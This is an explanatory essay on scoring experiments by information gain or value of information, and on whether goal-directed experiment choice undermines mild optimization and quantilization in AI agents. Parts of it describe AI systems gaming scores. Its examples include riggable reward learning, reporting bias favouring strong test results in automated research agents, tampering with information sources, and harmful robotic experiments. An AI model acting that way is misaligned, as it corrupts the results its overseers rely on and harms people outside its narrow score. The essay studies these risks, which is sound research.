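# Choosing experiments for their value to a goal, and whether this undoes mild optimization in AI agents

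## How an experiment's worth is scored, and what mild optimization means

Experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing what to investigate. Researchers with limited budgets cannot run every possible study, so the field provides formulas for scoring the candidates and usually advises running the one with the highest score. Mild optimization is an idea from artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. A system that optimizes mildly pursues its goal well enough and then stops, without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Such a system may still need to gather information before it acts, and if it chooses experiments by the standard formulas, it is maximizing again, this time over experiments. Few authors have asked whether this brings back the dangers that mild optimization was meant to remove, or whether choosing the experiment partly at random would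 avoid them.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem with a team of researchers who want an advanced machine-learning system to plan the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but disapprove of one to build large numbers of robotic laboratories that would run fast, efficient experiments and do great harm to the biosphere. Both plans would produce information, and a score that counts only progress towards the cure could well rank the robotic laboratories first.

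AI agents now carry out research tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up AI research, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished, without human help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours.

In this subject, an "experiment" is any action that an agent takes at least partly for what the result will reveal, so a blood test and a building full of robots both count. The "final decision" is the choice that the information is for, such as which remedy to give to patients.

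### Mild optimization and the damage from a flawed score

Hard optimization means searching a set of options and taking the one with the highest score. A standard example of where this can lead is an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. Suppose its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome, has the value 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 if none is. A second pink car adds no utility, but the system can never be completely certain that the first one is pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success scores higher than a plan with a 0.999 chance. As long as using more energy raises the probability even slightly, the highest-scoring plan uses more energy, whereas a mild optimizer would just paint the car and stop.

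Taylor and colleagues make the same point with the example of a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips. It might put every resource it can reach into checking that the count is right and that its sensors were working when it counted. They want a system that will very likely do its task reasonably well, with plans no more ingenious than the task needs. They pose this as an open problem and offer no finished definition. One obstacle is that nobody has a good measure of how hard a system is optimizing, so designers cannot simply penalize a system for optimizing too hard.

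Engineers practise mild optimization in ad hoc ways. They stop training a learning algorithm early, because a model that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. Makers of computer games limit how many moves ahead a chess program searches, so that the human player has a chance. Many AI systems in 2016 were also mild only because they lacked resources and capability. Taylor and colleagues expected these limits to become a less reliable source of mildness as systems improved.

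Satisficing is an obvious candidate for a definition of mild optimization, but it doesn't rule out extreme plans. The economist Herbert Simon used the term for accepting any option that clears a threshold. A satisficing system would adopt any plan with, say, a 99.9% chance of success. This leads to mild behaviour if the system considers easy plans before extreme ones, but nothing guarantees that it will. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would clear the threshold. A satisficer could also accept a plan to build a maximizer to do the job.

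This matters mainly because, in practice, the score measures only part of what people want, or something that usually goes along with it. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimizing a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, will often set the rest to extreme values. The result can be very bad if people care about one of those other variables, such as the state of the biosphere in the Parkinson's case.

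The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four ways this happens, and the differences matter because some happen without warning.

- Regressional: the score is the true value plus some error, and whoever selects for a high score also selects for a lucky error. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a true value that varies with a variance of 1 and a measurement that is off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards at even odds. The options at the top of that list are there almost entirely because of the error.
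- Causal: the score and the goal go together, but raising the score does not raise the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Extremal: the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range of options and comes apart from it at the far end. Weak optimization never reaches the far end, so the score looks sound until the day it fails.
- Adversarial: some other agent manipulates the score. In a rich enough space of options, a search can itself turn up options that work like such an agent.

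These four appear roughly in the order listed as optimization becomes more powerful. A flawed score may therefore be good enough for a rule that optimizes it weakly but disastrous for one that optimizes it as hard as possible.

Optimization pressure is how far a selection rule shifts choices away from what the agent would choose without the score. Suppose an agent has 1,000 research plans to choose from, and the top-scoring plan ranks first only because the score omits the harm it does. An agent that picks at random, with every plan equally likely, chooses the harmful plan one time in a thousand, while a hard optimizer chooses it every time. The score and its flaw are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the selection rule.

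In 2015, Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the 2016 agenda, proposed a rule between these extremes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her proposal, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash on the way. Her alternative, the quantilizer, needs a probability distribution over options, called the base distribution, that people trust as a whole. For research plans, it might be the distribution of experiments that human scientists would propose. The quantilizer ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and draws at random from that fraction.

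With the 1,000 plans and *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the 100 highest-scoring plans and draws one at random. The harmful plan is among them, so its chance of being drawn rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. With *q* = 1 the quantilizer ignores the score, and with *q* = 0.001 it keeps only the highest-scoring plan, which is hard optimization. Demski and Garrabrant compare the idea to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The person taking it is very probably safe, even without inspecting it. Under suitable assumptions, drawing at random guarantees an upper limit on the expected harm, and this limit rises as *q* gets smaller.

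### Two ways to score an experiment

Statisticians were scoring experiments long before anyone worried about AI systems doing so. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey of the field, credits the decision-theoretic approach to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley and also points to the 1961 work of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. The approach starts from a utility function *u*(ξ, *y*, θ), the worth of running an experiment with design ξ and observing the result *y* when the true state of the world is θ. Before the experiment nobody knows the result or the true state, so one averages over both:

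U(ξ) = E[ *u*(ξ, Y, Θ) ]

The best design maximizes U. Everything else depends on the choice of *u*, and two choices matter most for this question.

Lindley's choice was information. The entropy of an unknown quantity, H(Θ), measures how uncertain someone is about it. A quantity with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, one with four equally likely values has 2 bits, and one whose value is certain has none. The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the entropy now minus the entropy that will remain, on average, after the result:

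EIG = H(Θ) − H(Θ | Y)

The expected reduction in uncertainty equals the mutual information between the unknown and the result, the standard measure of how much information each carries about the other. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the result is statistically independent of the unknown. An individual result can still increase uncertainty. For example, a test result can lower someone's confidence in a diagnosis from 90% to 50%, even though the test was worth having in expectation.

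The other score looks at what the information is for. The value of information (VOI) compares two situations. In the first, the agent makes the final decision now and takes the option with the best expected utility. In the second, it waits for the result and takes whichever option is best in the light of it. VOI is the expected utility of waiting minus the expected utility of deciding now:

VOI = E[ max over decisions of E(utility | Y) ] − max over decisions of E(utility)

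Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this way of valuing experiments, and the engineer Ronald Howard brought it into decision analysis in 1966. EIG is measured in bits, while VOI is measured in the units of the final decision's outcome, such as money, lives or, in the example below, the chance of a cure.

The two scores are closely related, although their units differ. As the survey recounts, José-Miguel Bernardo showed in 1979 that EIG can be derived from a decision problem in which an agent publishes a probability distribution for the unknown and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The best report is the prior before the experiment and the posterior afterwards, and the expected improvement in payoff is exactly the EIG. So an agent that ranks experiments by EIG acts as if its payoff depended only on how good its published beliefs will be.

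Goal-oriented design is a middle course between scoring an experiment by what it reveals about all the unknowns and scoring it by its value to the final decision. The experimenter picks one quantity of interest and computes the expected information gain about that quantity alone. If the quantity is a function Z of the unknowns, the score is the mutual information between Z and the result. This score can never exceed the expected information gain about all the unknowns, and the experiment that maximizes it can be very different from the one that maximizes the gain about all the unknowns. The survey shows this with the placement of a sensor used to predict where a drifting pollutant will be.

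The rule for choosing is the same whichever score is used. *Optimal experimental design* defines the optimal design throughout as the one that maximizes its criterion, and the older criteria it covers, which go by letters such as A, D and E, differ only in what they maximize or minimize. Since a 1959 paper by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, statisticians have often treated a design as a probability measure over the places where one could take an observation. The probabilities are shares of the observation budget, so a weight of 0.3 on a dosage means that 30% of the patients get that dosage. The statistician still finds these weights by maximizing and does not choose the design at random. Standard Bayesian design is therefore hard optimization in the plain sense of the term, with experiments as the options.

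### An example with two drugs

A doctor has to choose between two drugs for a disease. Drug A is known to cure 60% of patients. Drug B is new and cures either 90% or 30%, which the doctor considers equally likely. Utility is the chance that the patient recovers. If the doctor decides now, drug A gives 0.60, and drug B gives half of 0.90 plus half of 0.30, which is also 0.60, so the best decision now is worth 0.60.

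Three experiments are available, all of them free, and there is time for only one.

A perfect trial of drug B reveals which of the two cure rates is right. Half the time, it shows that B cures 90% of patients, and the doctor prescribes B. Otherwise, it shows that B cures 30%, and the doctor prescribes A. The expected chance of recovery is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75, so the trial is worth 0.15. It settles a question with two equally likely answers, so its EIG is 1 bit.

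A cheaper test gives the right answer about drug B only 80% of the time. After a favourable result, the doctor believes with probability 0.8 that B is the good drug, so B's expected cure rate is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. After an unfavourable result, B's expected cure rate falls to 0.42 and the doctor prescribes A. Each result comes up half the time, so the expected chance of recovery is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.69 and the test is worth 0.09. The test reduces the entropy of the doctor's beliefs from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, the entropy of an 80–20 split, so the EIG is 0.28 bits.

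The remaining experiment is a laboratory assay that identifies which of four equally likely chemical structures an unrelated compound has, for a gain of 2 bits. The result has no bearing on either drug, so the doctor prescribes as before and the assay is worth nothing.

| Experiment | EIG about all unknowns | EIG about drug B only | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trial of drug B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.15 |
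| 80%-accurate test of drug B | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.09 |
| Assay of the unrelated compound | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

If the doctor ranks the experiments by EIG over all unknowns, she runs the assay and learns a good deal of chemistry, but this doesn't help the patient. She runs the trial instead if she ranks them by VOI, or if she uses goal-oriented design with drug B's cure rate as the quantity of interest.

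The trial scores higher than the 80%-accurate test in all three columns because it provides all the information that the test does. Anyone who has the perfect trial's result can simulate the weaker test by randomly reversing that result one time in five. The survey describes a requirement, which goes back to David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s, that any proper measure of information should rank one experiment at least as high as another if the first can be used to simulate the second in this way. Neither the assay nor the trial can be used to simulate the other, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them, and which one comes out ahead depends on the choice of score.

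Goal-oriented EIG and VOI can also disagree, even when an experiment tests exactly what matters to the decision. Suppose the doctor had initially given drug B only a one-in-ten chance of being the good one. The 80%-accurate test would still provide about 0.1 bits of information about B. But a favourable result would raise the doctor's belief to only about 0.31, at which B's expected cure rate is 0.48, well below drug A's 0.60. The doctor would prescribe A after either result, so the test's VOI would be zero. A perfect trial would still have a VOI of 0.03, because one time in ten the doctor would learn from it that B is better.

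### Why free information never lowers a maximizer's expected utility

No experiment in the example has a negative VOI. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof that, for an agent that maximizes expected utility, a free experiment never lowers the expected utility of the final decision, and raises it if the result might change the decision. Skyrms sets out the proof and its assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The drug trial shows how the proof works. Each entry in the following table is the chance of a trial result multiplied by the chance of recovery with each drug, given that result.

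| Trial result | Prescribe A | Prescribe B |
|---|---|---|
| B cures 90% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B cures 30% | 0.30 | 0.15 |

A doctor who decides now has to pick one column and gets its total, which is 0.60 for either drug. A doctor who waits can pick the better entry in each row, 0.45 in the upper one and 0.30 in the lower one, and gets 0.75. Waiting can never give a lower total, because a doctor who waits can still choose the same column in every row. This holds for any number of results and options. The two totals are equal when a single column is best in every row, as in the variant where the doctor prescribes drug A whatever the test shows.

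The same fact can be shown on a graph, which makes clear where the value comes from. Let *p* be the doctor's probability that drug B is the good one. Drug A is worth 0.60 at every *p*. Drug B is worth 0.30 + 0.60*p*, a straight line that climbs from 0.30 to 0.90. The best decision is worth the larger of the two, so its value stays at 0.60 until *p* reaches one half and then climbs to 0.90. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, so the same holds for any number of drugs.

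An informative experiment spreads out the doctor's possible beliefs. The perfect trial moves *p* from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, and the 80%-accurate test moves it to 0.2 or 0.8. In both cases the possible new beliefs average out to the old one, as the rules of probability require. The expected value after the experiment lies on the straight line between the two new points, and the value of deciding now lies on the curve below it. The gap between them is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 for the trial and 0.69 − 0.60 = 0.09 for the weaker test. The assay leaves *p* unchanged, so there is no gap. A wider spread gives more value only if it carries the belief across the kink at one half, where the best decision changes. Jensen's inequality is the general result that the line never falls below a convex curve.

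Skyrms found the idea in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, with a drawing of the convex curve. Skyrms also showed that the argument holds even when the experiment's result is not a clean fact that one could write down. It is enough that the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as legitimate learning, so that its present probabilities equal the average of the ones it expects to have.

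The theorem assumes that running the experiment loses the agent nothing it values. If there is a loss, the experiment is worth running only when its VOI exceeds that loss, measured in the same units. The agent must also expect to learn correctly from the result and choose well afterward. Skyrms describes two agents who have no reason to want the information: a prisoner who is about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks the worst option on purpose.

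Good's theorem also depends on the theory of choice. Good used the framework of the statistician L. J. Savage, which treats acts, states of the world and consequences as separate. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent judges an act partly by what the act is evidence for. Skyrms's example is a version of Newcomb's problem. An opaque box contains a million dollars if a good predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars. The player may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential theorist refuses, reasoning that he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and that taking both is evidence that the opaque one is empty. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes further and calls the general conclusion "clearly false", blaming the presuppositions of the proof.

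Skyrms points out another presupposition, which is the important one for AI agents: running the experiment must not change the world in any way that matters to the final decision. His example is a scene from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott asks for the last time whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The robotic laboratories in the search for a Parkinson's cure would break the same condition on a much larger scale. Their experiments would alter the world that the patients have to live in, and a VOI calculation that treats them only as sources of information leaves that harm out of the score.

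## The view that choosing experiments for a goal is already hard optimization

An obvious fix for a score that ignores an experiment's effects on the world is to count the information the experiment yields, the resources it uses and everything else it changes. On a strict view, an agent that chooses experiments this way is a hard optimizer, because choosing an experiment is part of choosing a plan, and the agent takes the plan with the highest expected utility.

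### The best experiment is the first step of the best plan

A policy specifies what to do first and what to do after every possible observation. In the two-drug example, a doctor who runs no experiment has two policies, to prescribe A or to prescribe B. The perfect trial has two possible results, so a doctor who runs it can match results to drugs in four ways. The 80%-accurate test also allows four, and the assay, which can find any of four structures, allows sixteen. That makes 26 policies, each with an expected chance of recovery. Running the perfect trial and prescribing the drug it favors gives 0.75, while running it and prescribing the other drug gives 0.45. All sixteen policies that begin with the assay give 0.60, even one that prescribes drug B only if the compound has the third structure.

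A doctor who ranks the experiments by VOI, runs the best one and then picks the better drug ends up with the 0.75 policy. So does a doctor who lists all 26 policies and takes the highest. The two methods always agree. If δ is the rule that turns each result into a decision, then

max over ξ of E[ max over decisions of E(utility | Y) ] = max over ξ and δ of E[ utility of δ(Y) ]

The two sides are equal because a rule can contain a different decision for each result, so the best rule consists of the best decision for each result. VOI then subtracts the value of deciding now, which is the same for every experiment, so the ranking doesn't change.

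Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *Action-BED*, turned this equality into a working method. They train two neural networks together, one to choose experiments and one to choose the final action, and both minimize the same expected loss. They credit Lindley and the statistician Philip Dawid with earlier versions for single experiments. They also prove a converse. Under some technical conditions, for any proper way of scoring uncertainty, there is at least one decision problem for which reducing that uncertainty is optimal. Bernardo's result about EIG is the special case in which the score is entropy.

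With several experiments in a row, the number of policies grows very fast, but the principle stays the same. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, a 2026 tutorial, explains that the best next experiment depends on the expected outcomes of all the decisions that follow it. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) adds the decision of when to stop, and still finds the rules for choosing experiments and for stopping by maximizing one expected utility. An agent that plans fully therefore picks its first experiment by searching over whole experimental programmes.

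Economists have begun to design trials in this way. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (Higbee, 2025) treats the design of a trial and the choice of a public policy as a single two-stage problem. An exact solution would have to specify a policy for every dataset the trial might produce, so Higbee approximates it. One application is Progresa, a programme that pays families on condition that their children attend school. When the goal is to raise graduation rates and narrow the gap between girls and boys, the method needs an estimated 60% fewer observations than the original experiment to find equally effective subsidies. The resulting experiment enrols only secondary school children and offers them large payments, because the subsidy makes the most difference at that age. The goal determines who takes part and what they are offered. If the measure of welfare left out some harm to younger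 children, this experiment would collect no data that could reveal it.

Other flaws in the utility function also affect the choice of experiment. Suppose drug B damages the kidneys badly enough to cancel out 0.35 of a recovery, but the doctor's utility function counts only recoveries. By that function, the perfect trial still has a VOI of 0.15. But drug B is worth at most 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, which is less than drug A's 0.60, so the doctor should never prescribe it. A doctor who runs the trial prescribes B half the time and gets a true average of 0.575, while a colleague who prescribes drug A without investigating gets 0.60. Good's theorem guarantees only that free information won't lower the expected value of the utility function the agent maximizes, which here leaves out kidney damage.

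### Experiments that raise the score directly

The trial in the example changes only the doctor's beliefs, which is unusual. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a general framework for agents that can't observe the full state of the world, such as a robot finding its way around an office building. The framework makes no distinction between acting to change the world and acting to gain information, because in general every action does both. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that crashes into a wall learns that it has reached a dead end. An optimal agent weighs what an action reveals together with the reward it brings and how it changes the world.

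The doctor's utility is the cure rate her clinic records. She could also adopt a new enrolment protocol that admits more patients with mild disease and turns away some of the sickest. This would raise the recorded rate by 0.10 whichever drug she prescribes, but it would provide no information about either drug and improve no patient's chance of being cured.

| Option | Gain from information | Gain from direct effects | Total expected utility |
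|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trial of drug B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Enrolment protocol | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 80%-accurate test of drug B | 0.09 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Assay of the unrelated compound | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

An agent that maximizes total expected utility chooses the enrolment protocol over the 80%-accurate test if the perfect trial is unavailable. If the perfect trial is available and the agent can design its own experiments, it can get both advantages by running that trial on the selected patients, which scores 0.85.

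The total gain from any experiment splits into the same two parts. The direct part is how much the expected utility of the best decision changes if the agent runs the experiment but never looks at the result. The information part is the further gain from looking at the result. By Good's theorem, the information part is never negative, but the direct part can be. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarizes a similar distinction. A variable has value of information if a decision-maker would benefit from knowing it before deciding, and value of control if the decision-maker would benefit from setting it. Here the mix of patients has only value of control.

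If the score leaves out an experiment's direct effects, the robotic laboratories count as harmless, but including those effects gives the agent a reason to run experiments for their side effects. Including them is often right, since a clinical trial should account for its participants' health. Higbee points to many algorithms for adaptive experiments that maximize welfare both during and after the experiment. *Active Inference with People* (2026) contrasts Lindley's aim of gaining knowledge with designs that score each treatment by the expected reward of its outcome, and lists clinical trials among the obvious uses of such designs. The danger comes from combining this kind of score with a flawed measure of reward, such as recorded cures.

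Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which concerns agents that must learn their goal. They imagine a child who will pursue whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If both parents are sure to give the same advice, asking either one reveals a fact about the world. But if the child already knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the choice of whom to ask determines the answer, so a child who maximizes reward asks the mother and learns nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

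An ordinary Bayesian agent can't rig its beliefs like this, because its possible new beliefs must average out to its current one whichever experiment it runs. Rossa and colleagues rely on the same condition. The enrolment protocol gets around it by changing the recorded outcome rather than the doctor's beliefs. The condition also isn't always enough to stop agents that learn their goals from manipulating what they learn. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards. Each reward is still equally likely, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

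Evidence from current AI research agents is mixed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems that carry out entire research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented classification task. The systems had to choose 4 of 20 benchmarks, and saw only a coded name and the best previous score for each. They tended to choose benchmarks with high previous scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list. They did not favour the benchmarks on which their own methods did well. A more serious bias appeared later, when the systems used an internal reward to decide which experiments to report. The reward favoured strong test results even when training or validation results were weak.

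*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found the opposite tendency in two case studies. The researchers read the agents' raw outputs and code and found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant misrepresenting or hiding results to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents first made more marketable claims, then dropped them in favour of negative results. Neither study asked agents to maximize expected utility over experiments, so both test the strict view only indirectly. Still, the reporting bias that Luo and colleagues found arose at a step where selection was based on a score.

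### How maximization can enter a mild agent

Even if a designer builds an agent to pursue its goal mildly, the agent still has to carry out smaller steps, such as listing possible experiments and picking one. At each step, code that takes the top option is as easy to write as code that takes a random good one. Rossa and colleagues note that the optimal design policy is deterministic, so an engineer who follows the standard theory has no reason to add randomness. The agent could also pass the task to ordinary experiment-design software, which maximizes. Taylor and colleagues warned that a satisficer might accept a plan to build a maximizer, and a maximizing subroutine for choosing experiments is a small, everyday example of this.

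In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern (2016) gives a reason to expect more and more steps of this kind. "Tool AIs" only provide information and leave people to act on it, as a map application suggests a route without driving the car. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools even at providing information, because learning well involves choosing what to learn from. An image classifier that has 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat needs more photographs of cats, and it will do better if it can ask for them. Children similarly ask their parents about whatever they are most unsure of. Gwern lists other useful choices, including how long to compute and which experiments to run.

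In a toy problem that Gwern cites, a learner that chooses its own examples can reach an error rate of ε with on the order of log(1/ε) examples, while a learner that takes examples at random needs on the order of 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand, ignoring constant factors. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because in those cases it can stop acting and just communicate. Good's theorem has the same logic, since having more options never lowers the maximum.

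This argument about performance and competition explains why developers will want systems that choose their own data, but it doesn't show that choosing data by a score is dangerous in itself. Picking training examples or tuning a neural network's settings is much more limited than unrestricted action in the world.

A broader argument starts from what large research projects require. Nobody can give an AI system a list of steps for curing cancer, because nobody knows the steps. People can specify only the outcome, and the obstacles are too varied and unfamiliar to prepare for each one. A system that succeeds has to work out new strategies as it goes, recognize what it doesn't know and decide which experiments to run. A human supervisor who made those decisions would need to understand the problem deeply, and the work would slow to the supervisor's pace.

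The argument concludes that such a system will behave, at least approximately, as if it chooses actions for their consequences. In the purest case, its goal depends only on the final state of the world, not on the actions that led to it. A cure from careful trials would therefore count the same as one from the robotic laboratories.

This argument supports only the claim that choosing experiments for a goal is goal-directed search, which is weaker than hard optimization. It allows for constraints on the methods and for imperfect pursuit of the goal. A human scientist working on a cure fits the description but rarely looks for the highest-scoring experiment. Proposals such as Scientist AI, which would seek knowledge without pursuing outcomes, reject the argument's starting point.

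### How much an experiment can be worth

The main reply to the strict view is that even a hard optimizer will give up only so much for information. No experiment can be worth more than perfect information, or learning the truth outright, because an agent that knows the truth can already choose the best option. In the two-drug example, perfect information is worth 0.15. If an experiment's drawbacks outweigh that and it has no other benefit, the doctor won't run it, however well designed it is.

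Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove a similar limit for a whole series of investigations. They consider an agent that can gather evidence before it acts, at a fixed cost *c* for each computation or sample. The expected number of computations or samples that an optimal agent runs is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. The agent could always stop immediately, so its expected total cost can't exceed the expected improvement in its decision, which can't exceed the value of perfect information. If each test costs the doctor 0.01, she will run at most 15 on average. A policy with an infinite expected number of tests would have a value of negative infinity, so an optimal agent stops with probability one.

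The limit applies to the average, and an individual search can run longer. Suppose the doctor can repeat the 80%-accurate test, with independent errors each time. One favourable and one unfavourable result return her to her original estimate, and if the tests are cheap enough, she tests again. Results could keep cancelling in this way for any length of time, though longer searches are less likely. Hay and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

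Repeating the test also shows why looking further ahead can lead to more experiments. After one favourable result, a second test is worth nothing by itself. If it came out unfavourable, the doctor's belief would return to one half, where the two drugs are equally good, so she would lose nothing by still prescribing B. But a pair of further tests is worth about 0.03, because there is a 16% chance that both come out unfavourable, and she would then gain 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18 by switching to A. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent that looks only one step ahead would continue, the optimal agent would too. The short-sighted agent tends to stop too early. *Learning to select computations* (2017) shows that if decisions keep improving with more computation, the value of a computation lies between its immediate VOI and the value of perfect information.

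These results show that a hard optimizer stops searching if each step lowers its score. It still isn't mild, because it takes the highest-scoring option until it stops. The limit also covers only the information part of the score, because Hay and colleagues model evidence that leaves the options unchanged, such as evidence from a simulation. The perfect trial on selected patients gains 0.25 compared with deciding now. Perfect information accounts for 0.15 of that gain, and the enrolment accounts for the other 0.10.

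The limit also depends on what the utility function counts against an experiment. If each test subtracts 0.01 from utility, the doctor runs at most 15 on average. If each subtracts 0.0001, the limit is 1,500, and if tests subtract nothing, there is no limit. When an agent's utility function leaves out the biosphere, damage to the biosphere doesn't count against the robotic laboratories. The same problem affects the system that has to make exactly 1,000 paperclips. If it is 99.9999% sure of its count, perfect information is worth at most a millionth of its maximum utility. But if the system has no other use for its resources, even that is enough reason to use all of them for checking.

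Large stakes have much the same effect as low costs. Suppose the doctor's decision will determine the treatment of a billion patients, and she is already 99.9% sure that drug B is the good one. Perfect information helps only if B is bad, which has a probability of one in a thousand, and it then adds 0.30 recoveries per patient. The expected gain is 0.0003 recoveries per patient, or 300,000 in total. An agent that insists on the best drug, rather than a good enough one, will give up almost 300,000 recoveries to remove the remaining 0.1% of doubt. This may be sensible if recoveries are all that matters, because choosing the wrong drug would mean 300 million fewer of them. But if the experiment does harm that the utility function doesn't count, the agent will accept any amount of that harm for the same small gain in certainty.

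## The view that experiments can be chosen for knowledge alone

The strict view assumes that whatever chooses the experiments has a goal that the results will serve. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that scientific research doesn't need such an agent. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing any outcome in the world. People could still use it to design experiments, because anyone with good probability estimates can calculate how informative an experiment is likely to be. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit building the system.

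### How the 2025 proposal would choose experiments

The Scientist AI would hold many rival theories at once, each with a probability that depends on how well it predicts the data and how short its description is. Every extra bit in the description halves the theory's starting probability. A separate neural network, the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging over the theories. In the two-drug example, the theories are drug B's two possible cure rates, and averaging over them gives the next patient a 0.60 chance of recovery with drug B.

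Bengio and colleagues count an experiment as informative if its result is likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. This is Lindley's EIG, with the theories as the unknown. An exact calculation would have to go through every theory and every possible result, for more experiments than anyone could list. They therefore propose to train a network to estimate the gain from simulated results. To make one training example, the system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory at random according to the theories' current probabilities, and simulates a result on the assumption that this theory is true. The network then learns to predict the number

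log ( probability of the result if the theory is true ÷ probability of the result averaged over all theories )

The EIG is the average of this number over many simulations. For the 80%-accurate test, suppose the system has drawn the theory that drug B is good. A favourable result has a probability of 0.8 under that theory and 0.5 overall, which gives 0.68 bits. An unfavourable result has a probability of 0.2 under the theory and 0.5 overall, which gives −1.32 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits, and the other theory gives the same figure by symmetry. This matches the EIG calculated earlier, and the calculation doesn't require testing any patients.

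A second network, the experiment generator, proposes the experiments. Bengio and colleagues would train it as a GFlowNet, a kind of network that learns to sample options with probabilities that follow a score. The generator proposes an experiment more often the more it would reveal, but still proposes less informative ones. This differs from always taking the top-scoring experiment, though the difference depends partly on the GFlowNet's "temperature". Bengio and colleagues mention elsewhere in the same work that changing this setting can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer.

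A guardrail checks each proposal before anyone acts on it. The guardrail, which is also the Scientist AI, estimates the probability that the experiment would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and rejects the experiment if that probability is too high. People run or simulate the experiments that pass and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) gives people a larger role. Scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI system keeps a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it.

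Some evidence suggests that a model can supply the beliefs while a separate formula chooses the experiment. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares methods for picking the next experiment from a set of candidates in three areas of biology. An explicit EIG calculation using probability estimates from a model called Ibis0 extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best of the leading general-purpose models, though the two tied in one area. When Ibis0 was asked to pick directly, without time to reason, it did no better than other naive methods. The test measured how much information each method gained, so it doesn't show whether an open-ended generator would propose something harmful.

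If the doctor's system also includes theories about the unrelated compound, the generator will propose the assay more often than the trial of drug B, because EIG does not depend on what the knowledge is for. Bengio and colleagues expect that most investigations could use systems that specialize in one domain. Limiting the theories to those about drug B turns the method into goal-oriented design. People then bring in the goal by choosing the theories, before the system scores anything.

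### The warning about tampering

Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that an AI system that designs real-world experiments might try to "tamper with the sources of information gain". Even a system without goals could do this, because the generator learns to propose whatever the estimator scores highly. If an experiment gets a high score for a bad reason, the generator will propose it too often.

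An accurate estimator would give crude tampering a score of zero. Suppose a proposed trial includes a change to the laboratory's software, so that it reports a 90% cure rate whatever happens. That report is equally probable under both theories, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Two other cases are harder. The estimator may overestimate the value of an unusual experiment, and the generator will then favour that experiment because of the error. Or the interference may be informative, as when an experiment takes over other laboratories' instruments. An experiment might also give patients a dangerous dose because the theories' predictions differ most at high doses, and EIG has no term for harm to the patients.

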